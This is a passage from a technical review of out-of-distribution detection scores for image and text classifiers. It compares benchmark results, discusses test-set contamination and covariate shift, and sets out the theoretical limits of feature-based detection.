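Pretraining may also make the test easier in a way that would not carry over to truly new objects. The 980 classes of SSB-hard, one of the near-OOD sets, come from ImageNet-21K. A model pretrained on that collection may have already learned these classes from labelled images. Final training on ImageNet-1K removes them from the model's outputs, but the model may still produce distinctive features for their images.

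Architecture alone does not determine how well a score works. Among the ViT-B/16 models in these comparisons, energy's FPR95 ranges from 30.7% for one pretrained on ImageNet-21k to 88.5% for the one Guglielmo and Masana tested. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenOOD's post-hoc methods on two transformers from torchvision and expected better detection than with the ResNet-50, because both transformers are about five points more accurate. They found no clear advantage. ASH and ReAct did much worse on the transformers than on the ResNet, while relative Mahalanobis did far better.

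Zhang and colleagues also compared three classifiers with the same ViT-Base architecture, using only the MSP and MaxLogit scores. The first had ordinary supervised training. The second added a linear final layer to the features of DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels, and it detected OOD images better in every comparison. The third, CLIP, classifies by matching images to class descriptions. It did much better than the supervised model on far-OOD images but gave mixed results on near-OOD ones.

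### A comparison by rank

Averages like those above give most weight to the models and datasets where the scores differ most. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, compares ranks instead. It covers energy, MaxLogit, plain Mahalanobis and many other scores, but not plain kNN. The researchers tested the scores on two kinds of classifier, a convolutional VGG-13 trained from scratch and a fine-tuned pretrained ViT. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with its original classes, CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

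#### The metrics and the groups

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use two metrics, AURC and AUGRC, instead of AUROC. To compute both, they sort the inputs from the highest score to the lowest and accept them one at a time. A failure is an accepted input that should have been rejected. AURC is the average, over all steps, of failures as a share of the inputs accepted so far, while AUGRC averages failures as a share of all inputs. Lower is better for both.

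Suppose the sorted list is ID, ID, OOD, ID. The shares for AURC are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. For AUGRC they are 0, 0, 1/4 and 1/4, which average 0.125. When testing OOD detection, the researchers left out ID images that the classifier got wrong, so that flagging ordinary mistakes would not improve a score's results.

The study used four measures of distance between CLIP's representations of the images, then automatically clustered the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups. These groups differ from OpenOOD's. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, images of house numbers are mid here but far in OpenOOD. For Tiny ImageNet, the near group includes two collections of scenes. The "near" results from the two studies therefore cannot be combined.

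#### The statistical tests

The analysis has four steps:

1. Within each experimental condition, called a block, rank the scores from best to worst.
2. Apply the Friedman test, which asks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would allow.
3. If they do, compare every pair of scores with the Conover test, and use the Holm correction to allow for the large number of comparisons.
4. Connect any two scores that do not differ significantly, and find the largest groups in which every member is connected to every other.

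Step 4 avoids naming a single winner when the evidence is weak. Suppose A is significantly better than C, but B does not differ significantly from either. The groups are then A with B, and B with C. The top group is A with B. This excludes C, even though C does not differ significantly from B.

In an illustration with six scores and 15 blocks, the Friedman test gave a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻⁹. This overstates the strength of the evidence, because the blocks are not fully independent. They include repeated training runs on the same data and two metrics that measure nearly the same thing.

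#### Which scores won

The table lists the scores that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier pick out from the top groups:

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | MSP, GEN | MSP, GEN |
| Near | Energy, MaxLogit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA, ViM |
| Mid | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Far | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA, ViM |

GEN measures how widely the softmax probability is spread over the classes. CTM takes the highest cosine similarity between an input's features and any class's weight vector. fDBD measures how far the features are from the boundaries between classes. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient at the final layer, and kernel PCA measures the error in reconstructing a new input's features from the main patterns in the training features.

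Energy did well on the convolutional network when the OOD images were close to the training data, whereas OpenOOD found that it added almost nothing to MSP on such images. The networks, metrics and groups all differ, so the two findings do not directly conflict. With larger shifts and more classes, scores that use distances or angles between features did best. The summary of findings does not list plain Mahalanobis among the winners for either classifier. NNGuide did well across the convolutional results, which supports combining energy with nearest neighbours on such networks.

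GradNorm's performance also depends heavily on the classifier. It was consistently competitive on the fine-tuned ViT, but on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 it reached only 54.9% AUROC on near-OOD images and 57.6% on far-OOD images, where guessing would score 50%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's features often gather tightly around their class means, the means spread out evenly, and each class's weight vector aligns with its mean. Scores based on distance to the nearest class or neighbour then work well, because familiar images lie close to a mean and unfamiliar ones fall in the gaps between means. The VGG-13 networks came closer to this state than the ViT did. The explanation is reasonable, but the study's design cannot test it properly because the two classifiers differ in architecture, pretraining and training procedure,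 any of which could account for the change in which scores did best.

Two of the study's three training methods also differ from ordinary classification, one by adding a learned confidence output and the other by adding an option to abstain. The top groups combine results from all three methods, so they are a less direct guide for someone with a standard classifier.

### Changing the classifier instead of the score

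The differences between classifiers are often larger than those between scores. Müller and Hein's results on CIFAR show this most clearly. They compare small ResNets with transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on the CIFAR classes. The figures are average FPR95:

| ID dataset and network | MSP | Energy | kNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 56.4% | 39.2% | 45.6% | 69.5% | 46.2% |
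| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.6% | 80.2% | 76.6% | 79.5% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-S/16 | 52.2% | 36.1% | 31.9% | 25.5% | 18.6% |

On CIFAR-100, MSP on the transformer beats Mahalanobis++ on the ResNet by more than 20 points. The choice of score still matters on the transformer, where Mahalanobis++ accepts about a third as many OOD images as MSP. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, energy has the lowest FPR95, but Mahalanobis++ and kNN have slightly higher AUROCs (91.7% and 91.6%, against 91.1% for energy), so the choice of score there depends on the threshold the user plans to set.

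The same holds on ImageNet. EVA02-L, the most accurate of the 44 models, has an FPR95 of 27.0% with plain MSP, which is lower than Mahalanobis++ achieves on 32 of the 44 models. Müller and Hein also compared public pretrained models to a ResNet-50 trained contrastively for 700 epochs. With SSD+, the Mahalanobis detector designed for contrastive features, the ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of about 66% at best, while a large pretrained ConvNeXtV2 with Mahalanobis++ reached 18.4%.

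Smaller changes to training can also matter more than the choice between simple scores. AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each training image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of MSP on Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 77.5%. No score in the OpenOOD table beats MSP by that much on the same images. With ASH, AugMix raised AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%, so the gains from better training and a better score can add up.

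## Where the benchmark results stop applying

Nearly all the results so far come from tests on photographs of everyday things, in which the familiar images look much like the training images and the unfamiliar ones are supposed to contain none of the training classes. A deployed detector may have to work with images from a new camera, or with data that are not photographs at all. Some of the test sets also include images wrongly labelled as familiar or unfamiliar.

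### Familiar objects that look different

The standard OpenOOD tests leave out covariate shift. To measure its effect, Zhang and colleagues added more varied images of the ImageNet classes to the ID test set, including blurred and noisy photographs, drawings and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. In this test, which they call full-spectrum detection, the detector should accept all these images and still flag the OOD ones.

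On ImageNet-1K, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD detection and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD detection. The lower figures pool the original and altered images. Because a pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the two groups' AUROCs, MSP's near-OOD AUROC on the altered images alone must have been below 60.8%. On the 200-class version of the test, *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports a near-OOD AUROC of 54.4% for MSP, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

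The choice of score makes only a modest difference. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports average AUROCs over five OOD sets under covariate shift of 68.4% for energy, 64.9% for kNN and 63.4% for MSP. With thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, all three scores also accepted at least 80% of the OOD images. Training helps more in some cases. In Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test, training with AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7% for SHE, which compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class, but by only 2.4 points for MSP.

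Detection performance also depends on covariate shift in the OOD images. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorts unfamiliar ImageNet images by how far they differ from the training data in meaning and in appearance. Detectors on a ResNet-50 did best when the meaning differed a lot and the appearance only a little, so an unusual appearance doesn't necessarily make an unfamiliar object easier to flag.

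#### Is flagging them an error?

The full-spectrum figures depend on which inputs are labelled ID. For example, three blurred photographs of familiar objects, scoring 5.0, 3.5 and 2.9, could be added to the ten scores used earlier to explain AUROC. With the same detector and scores, AUROC falls from 88% to 77.5% if the blurred photographs count as ID, but rises to 90% if they count as OOD.

As noted earlier, a person would not call a blurry dog unknown. Zhang and colleagues also have a practical reason for counting such images as ID. If the detector flagged them, a system that withholds its answer for every flagged input would lose many answers the classifier could have got right.

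Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, take the opposite view for medical images. Hospitals often have little training data and can't share it freely, so a classifier may not cope with a new scanner, and a warning of the change is useful. They test whether detectors can separate shifted images from ordinary ones, and test detection of new classes separately. In one case, a classifier trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans receives CT scans of the same patients. The correct diagnosis is the same, but CT shows brain shrinkage less clearly, and they count the CT scans as near-OOD because they expect the classifier to be unreliable on them.

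Zhang and colleagues' results give this view some support. The ImageNet-1K classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% once the altered images were included, so it must have misclassified at least 45% of the altered images. Many of the alarms that lower AUROC in the full-spectrum test may have been for images the classifier got wrong.

A better test is to measure the classifier's accuracy on the inputs the detector accepts. Suppose a classifier is right on 540 of 1,000 blurred images, and the detector flags 400 of the 1,000, including 300 of the 460 mistakes. Accuracy is then 73% on the 600 accepted images, up from 54% on the full set, but the detector withholds 100 correct answers. A detector that flagged 400 images at random would, on average, withhold 216 correct answers and leave accuracy at 54%. Under either labelling convention, AUROC cannot distinguish these two detectors unless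 someone also records which answers were right.

Flagging a shifted image is a useful warning if the classifier fails on that image, and an error otherwise. A user who needs to know about every change of equipment would do better to test for those changes directly, because the detectors described here may be poor at finding them. Designers build and train image classifiers to ignore many changes in appearance, and Li and colleagues point out that this makes a classifier's predictions less useful for noticing such changes.

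### Test sets that contain the training classes

An OOD image for an ImageNet classifier should show none of the thousand ImageNet classes, even in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the most common OOD sets and found that many fail this condition. Sometimes the category overlaps with ImageNet, as when a set of places includes hayfields and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases, the picture also contains an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plate beside a table knife.

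The first column below gives the share of contaminated images. The other two give the results a perfect detector would get if the contaminated images scored like ordinary ID images.

| OOD set | Images showing an ImageNet class | Perfect detector, FPR95 | Perfect detector, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 70.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 71.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 79.2% |
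| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 89.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 98.8% |

These limits are rough, because an image with a half-hidden object in the background may score lower than a typical ID image, but they still change how the earlier tables should be interpreted. SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average for ImageNet, so a perfect detector would average about 90%. The best post-hoc result, 78%, is therefore closer to the limit than it looks. The FPR95 values of 65% to 78% on Places in the 2022 kNN experiments on ImageNet cannot mean that detectors accepted that share of truly unfamiliar images.

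Contamination also penalises good classifiers. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but the background contains oranges, which belong to an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the benchmark counted the photograph as a missed outlier. A ResNet-50 mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but the benchmark counted this as a success because the model's confidence was low.

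#### How Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO

NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled it in two stages:

1. They chose candidate categories, mostly animals and plants from the Species collection, and checked each against the definitions of the ImageNet classes. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because one reading of the class "orangutan" covers it. They allowed the northern elephant seal because it is not a sea lion.
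2. They looked at every image themselves, with a transformer's five most likely ImageNet classes displayed beside it as a reminder. They removed any image with a visible or doubtful ID object, and any in which the intended object was missing.

This left NINCO with 5,879 images in 64 categories. A transformer supplied the object names shown on screen as reminders, which could have made the set slightly easier for similar transformers, because people are more likely to notice an object when they can see its name. The categories were chosen to be difficult, so results on NINCO do not predict how often a deployed detector will miss an outlier. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a larger hand-checked alternative, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

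#### What changed after cleaning

Removing contaminated images from the older sets lowered FPR95 substantially, and by more for the stronger detector. With a vision transformer on Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for Mahalanobis. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained an ImageNet object.

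Rankings changed as well. On one pretrained transformer, ViM had the best average on the older sets, but plain Mahalanobis was best on NINCO, and relative Mahalanobis moved from sixth place to second. The next table gives FPR95 on NINCO, averaged over its 64 categories, for four of the 26 classifiers:

| Classifier | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
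| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 51.9% | 36.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 62.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 47.2% | 43.3% | 49.6% | 42.4% | 51.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-1K only | 64.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 60.6% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only | 72.4% | 77.9% | 85.9% | 69.5% | 77.9% |

On the cleaned test set, the kNN score did worse than MSP on 15 of the 26 classifiers, so contaminated test sets do not explain its weakness on near-OOD images. Cleaning makes the figures more trustworthy, but the best score still depends on the classifier.

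Detection performance varies widely between categories. The ViT-B with the Mahalanobis score was the best detector by this average, but it accepted 84% of donuts, which classifiers tend to confuse with bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which they tend to confuse with burritos. Someone who expects a particular kind of outlier should look at results for similar categories.

#### Classes seen in pretraining

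As noted for SSB-hard, a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may already have learned the classes of an OOD set. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining helped about equally on NINCO categories that occur in ImageNet-21K and on those that don't. But Li and colleagues found that MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for the best transformers and ConvNeXt models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while accuracy hardly changed. One possible explanation is that those networks trained on the test images themselves, since ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, while most NINCO images come from elsewhere.

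### Medicine, plankton and text

#### Medical images

OpenMIBOOD covers three medical tasks. The first is detecting dividing cells in tissue samples, with images from other types of cancer, some of them in dogs, as OOD. The second is identifying surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, with smoke in the picture as the covariate shift and instruments from other kinds of surgery as OOD. The third is recognising Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans, with scans of strokes, brain tumours, the heart and the abdomen as OOD.

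Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 post-hoc detectors on these tasks and concluded that the methods that do best on natural images are likely to do worse than others on medical ones. This is unsurprising, given how much the rankings change between two ResNet-50s trained on the same photographs. A hospital can't rely on an ImageNet ranking, whichever of the three families comes first.

#### Plankton

An underwater camera that monitors plankton also photographs rare species, bubbles, fragments and drifting particles. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) tested 22 post-hoc detectors on images from Daya Bay, China. They trained classifiers on 54 categories and used 26 other biological categories as near-OOD and 12 categories of bubbles and particles as far-OOD. A second far-OOD group contained standard image datasets, such as CIFAR-10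 and a set of house numbers. The table gives FPR95 first and AUROC second, in per cent, with ID images as the positive class for FPR95.

| Score | Other plankton | Bubbles and particles | Standard image sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 35.3 / 94.4 | 37.3 / 93.5 | 47.4 / 87.6 |
| Energy | 23.6 / 94.7 | 57.4 / 87.5 | 36.5 / 94.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 44.6 / 93.4 | 21.4 / 96.7 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.5 / 94.5 | 35.9 / 94.1 | 7.6 / 98.6 |
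| kNN | 32.9 / 94.9 | 28.4 / 95.2 | 10.1 / 98.1 |
| ViM | 23.1 / 96.3 | 13.8 / 97.6 | 0.0 / 100.0 |

Among the three families, energy had the lowest FPR95 on unfamiliar plankton and the highest on bubbles, while plain Mahalanobis did the reverse. The kNN score was in between on both. ViM, which combines the energy with a residual from the features, did best on both. Mahalanobis was almost perfect on the standard image sets, but this has little practical value because the plankton camera will not encounter subjects such as house numbers.

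These results are best cases, because Han and colleagues tried nine network architectures and reported each detector on the one where it performed best in the tests. The energy row combines results from two networks, a DenseNet for the other plankton and a vision transformer for the rest, so nobody could install the detector it describes. The transformer was also the least accurate classifier of the nine, at 90.5% compared with about 95% or more for the others. The detectors could rank differently if they all used the same network.

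Most images here show clutter, so the usual assumption that outliers are rare also fails. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 images show bubbles and particles and the other 1,000 show known plankton. If each detector's threshold is set to accept 950 of the plankton images, ViM also accepts about 1,240 images of clutter and energy accepts about 5,170. More than half of the images ViM accepts would then be clutter, even though it is the best detector, with an AUROC of 97.6%.

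#### Text

There is less evidence on text. For requests to a digital assistant, Ren and colleagues found that both Mahalanobis scores slightly outperformed MSP after fine-tuning, as reported earlier, and Talur and colleagues found that Mahalanobis with a shrunken covariance performed about as well as energy when training data were scarce. These experiments are not enough to rank all three families.

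Logit scores did very badly in a test by Li and colleagues. They used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI collection to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then gave it sentence pairs from two other collections, SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. The figures are FPR95:

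| OOD collection | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| QNLI | 82.6% | 88.4% | 88.3% |

Random guessing would give 95%, so the scores were useless for recognising SNLI as a new source. But SNLI has the same three answers as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and accepting a caption pair is not a mistake if the model still judges it correctly. QNLI is the fairer test because it has a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The scores were only slightly better than guessing on QNLI.

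The image results don't show how to apply these scores to a language model that generates text. Such a model produces a new set of logits for every word or word fragment, with one logit for each vocabulary entry instead of each class. An energy score then needs a rule for combining the values across a passage, and the Mahalanobis score has no obvious classes for which to compute means.

### The objection in principle

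Li and colleagues argue that better scores and cleaner test sets don't fix a deeper problem, which is that the scores don't directly measure whether an input is OOD. In their view, logit-based scores measure uncertainty about the label, as discussed earlier for the energy score, while feature-based scores measure only whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. Both quantities are often correlated with being OOD, but this isn't guaranteed.

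#### A dog with the features of a cat

A classifier trained only on cats and trucks might have two features, one that responds to wheels and one that responds to fur. Its final layer computes the cat logit as twice the fur feature minus the wheel feature, and the truck logit as twice the wheel feature minus the fur feature. A photograph of a cat produces a wheel feature of 0.5 and a fur feature of 4, so its logits are 7.5 for cat and −3 for truck. The energy score is 7.5 and the MSP is above 0.9999.

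A photograph of a dog, like one of a cat, shows fur and no wheels. If both produce the same two features, they have the same logits, energy and maximum softmax probability, the same distance from the cat mean, and the same nearest neighbours among the stored examples. Combining the scores doesn't help, because any formula gives the same result for both photographs, so any threshold either accepts both or flags both.

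Real features rarely coincide exactly, but the argument extends to distributions that overlap. Let p(f) and q(f) be the densities of the features for ID and OOD inputs, and let the overlap be

O = ∫ min(p(f), q(f)) df

which is 0 when the two never occur in the same place and 1 when they are identical. No score computed from the features can then have an AUROC above 1 − O²/2 or an FPR95 below O − 0.05. With an overlap of one half, the limits are 87.5% and 45%. With complete overlap they are 50% and 95%, which is guessing.

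Li and colleagues produced nearly this case with real images. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they used dogs as the OOD class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely because the network had not been trained to tell them apart.

The argument covers only scores computed from the last features or the logits. The two photographs have different pixels, so earlier layers may still separate them. Detectors that use several layers are therefore worth considering, although earlier layers also respond to many differences unrelated to class.

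#### How much of the error is unavoidable

Li and colleagues estimated the overlap on ImageNet by training a linear classifier to separate ID features from those of one OOD set, then testing it on other images from the same two sources. They call the classifier an Oracle because it is trained on the kind of outlier it must detect. They treat its error as unavoidable for any feature-based detector. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was more than five AUROC points even with the largest network they tried, a DINOv2 transformer pretrained on internet images.

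Another part of the error came from features that were irrelevant to the outliers being tested. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions, choosing the number that worked best on each OOD set, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist. The features contained the useful information, but selecting it required knowing which outliers to expect.

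Calling the Oracle's errors unavoidable goes somewhat too far. The Oracle is linear, while the Mahalanobis and kNN scores are not, so a curved boundary might separate images that it confuses. There is also a problem in the other direction. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted linear detectors of the same general kind in two ways, either with images from the OOD set used in the test or with images from other OOD sets only. The figures are AUROC, averaged over 11 networks for ImageNet and six architectures for CIFAR-100:

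| ID dataset | Fitted on the same OOD set | Fitted on other OOD sets | No OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

The last column shows a variant of the Mahalanobis score that needs no fitting on outliers. Much of the apparent gain from fitting on outliers came from recognising a particular dataset, and on CIFAR-100 the fitted detector did worse than this variant on a new OOD set. An Oracle's AUROC is therefore a poor target for a detector that must handle outliers of unknown origin. The finding also supports Li and colleagues' other point, that features which reveal one kind of outlier often fail to reveal another.

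#### Uncertainty about the label

Logit-based scores can also mistake an ambiguous but familiar image for an out-of-distribution one. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier should spread its probability across those classes. In tests by Li and colleagues, logit-based scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Classifiers can also fail in the opposite way, by being confident about an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues' main ImageNet example is the "striped" category of the Textures collection, on which logit-based scores did no better than chance. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues had noted that the striped pictures often show zebras, an ImageNet class, so some of that confidence is justified. The broader evidence does not depend on this category, since MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5% over 14 classifiers and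 three OOD sets.

#### Why a better model of the training data may not help

Modelling the training distribution more accurately may not improve detection. As the theorem behind the kNN score showed, the best decision rule also depends on the density of OOD inputs, which the training data do not determine. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking inputs by their true ID density amounts to flagging those far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Flagging only large values gives 92.1%, because the outliers tend to lie on that side. The second rule detects outliers better even though it describes the training data less accurately, but choosing it requires knowing where the outliers are.

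The Mahalanobis score also improved as its Gaussian model fit the ID data less well. Using ResNet-50 features for ImageNet, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the score into Euclidean distance. The fit worsened throughout, while the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

The objection rules out a guarantee, but the benchmarks show that on many classifiers the scores still find most plainly different images. How often they fail depends partly on which distinctions the classifier's features retain after training. The best detector on NINCO accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which ImageNet classifiers often mistake for sea lions. It used a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, and then fine-tuned on the thousand ImageNet-1K classes, which do not include them. A transformer that still used the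 ImageNet-21K classes classified 92% of the same pictures correctly and only 6% as sea lions. The difference is therefore visible in the photographs, but fine-tuning does not require a network to preserve it, which may be why the detector missed it.
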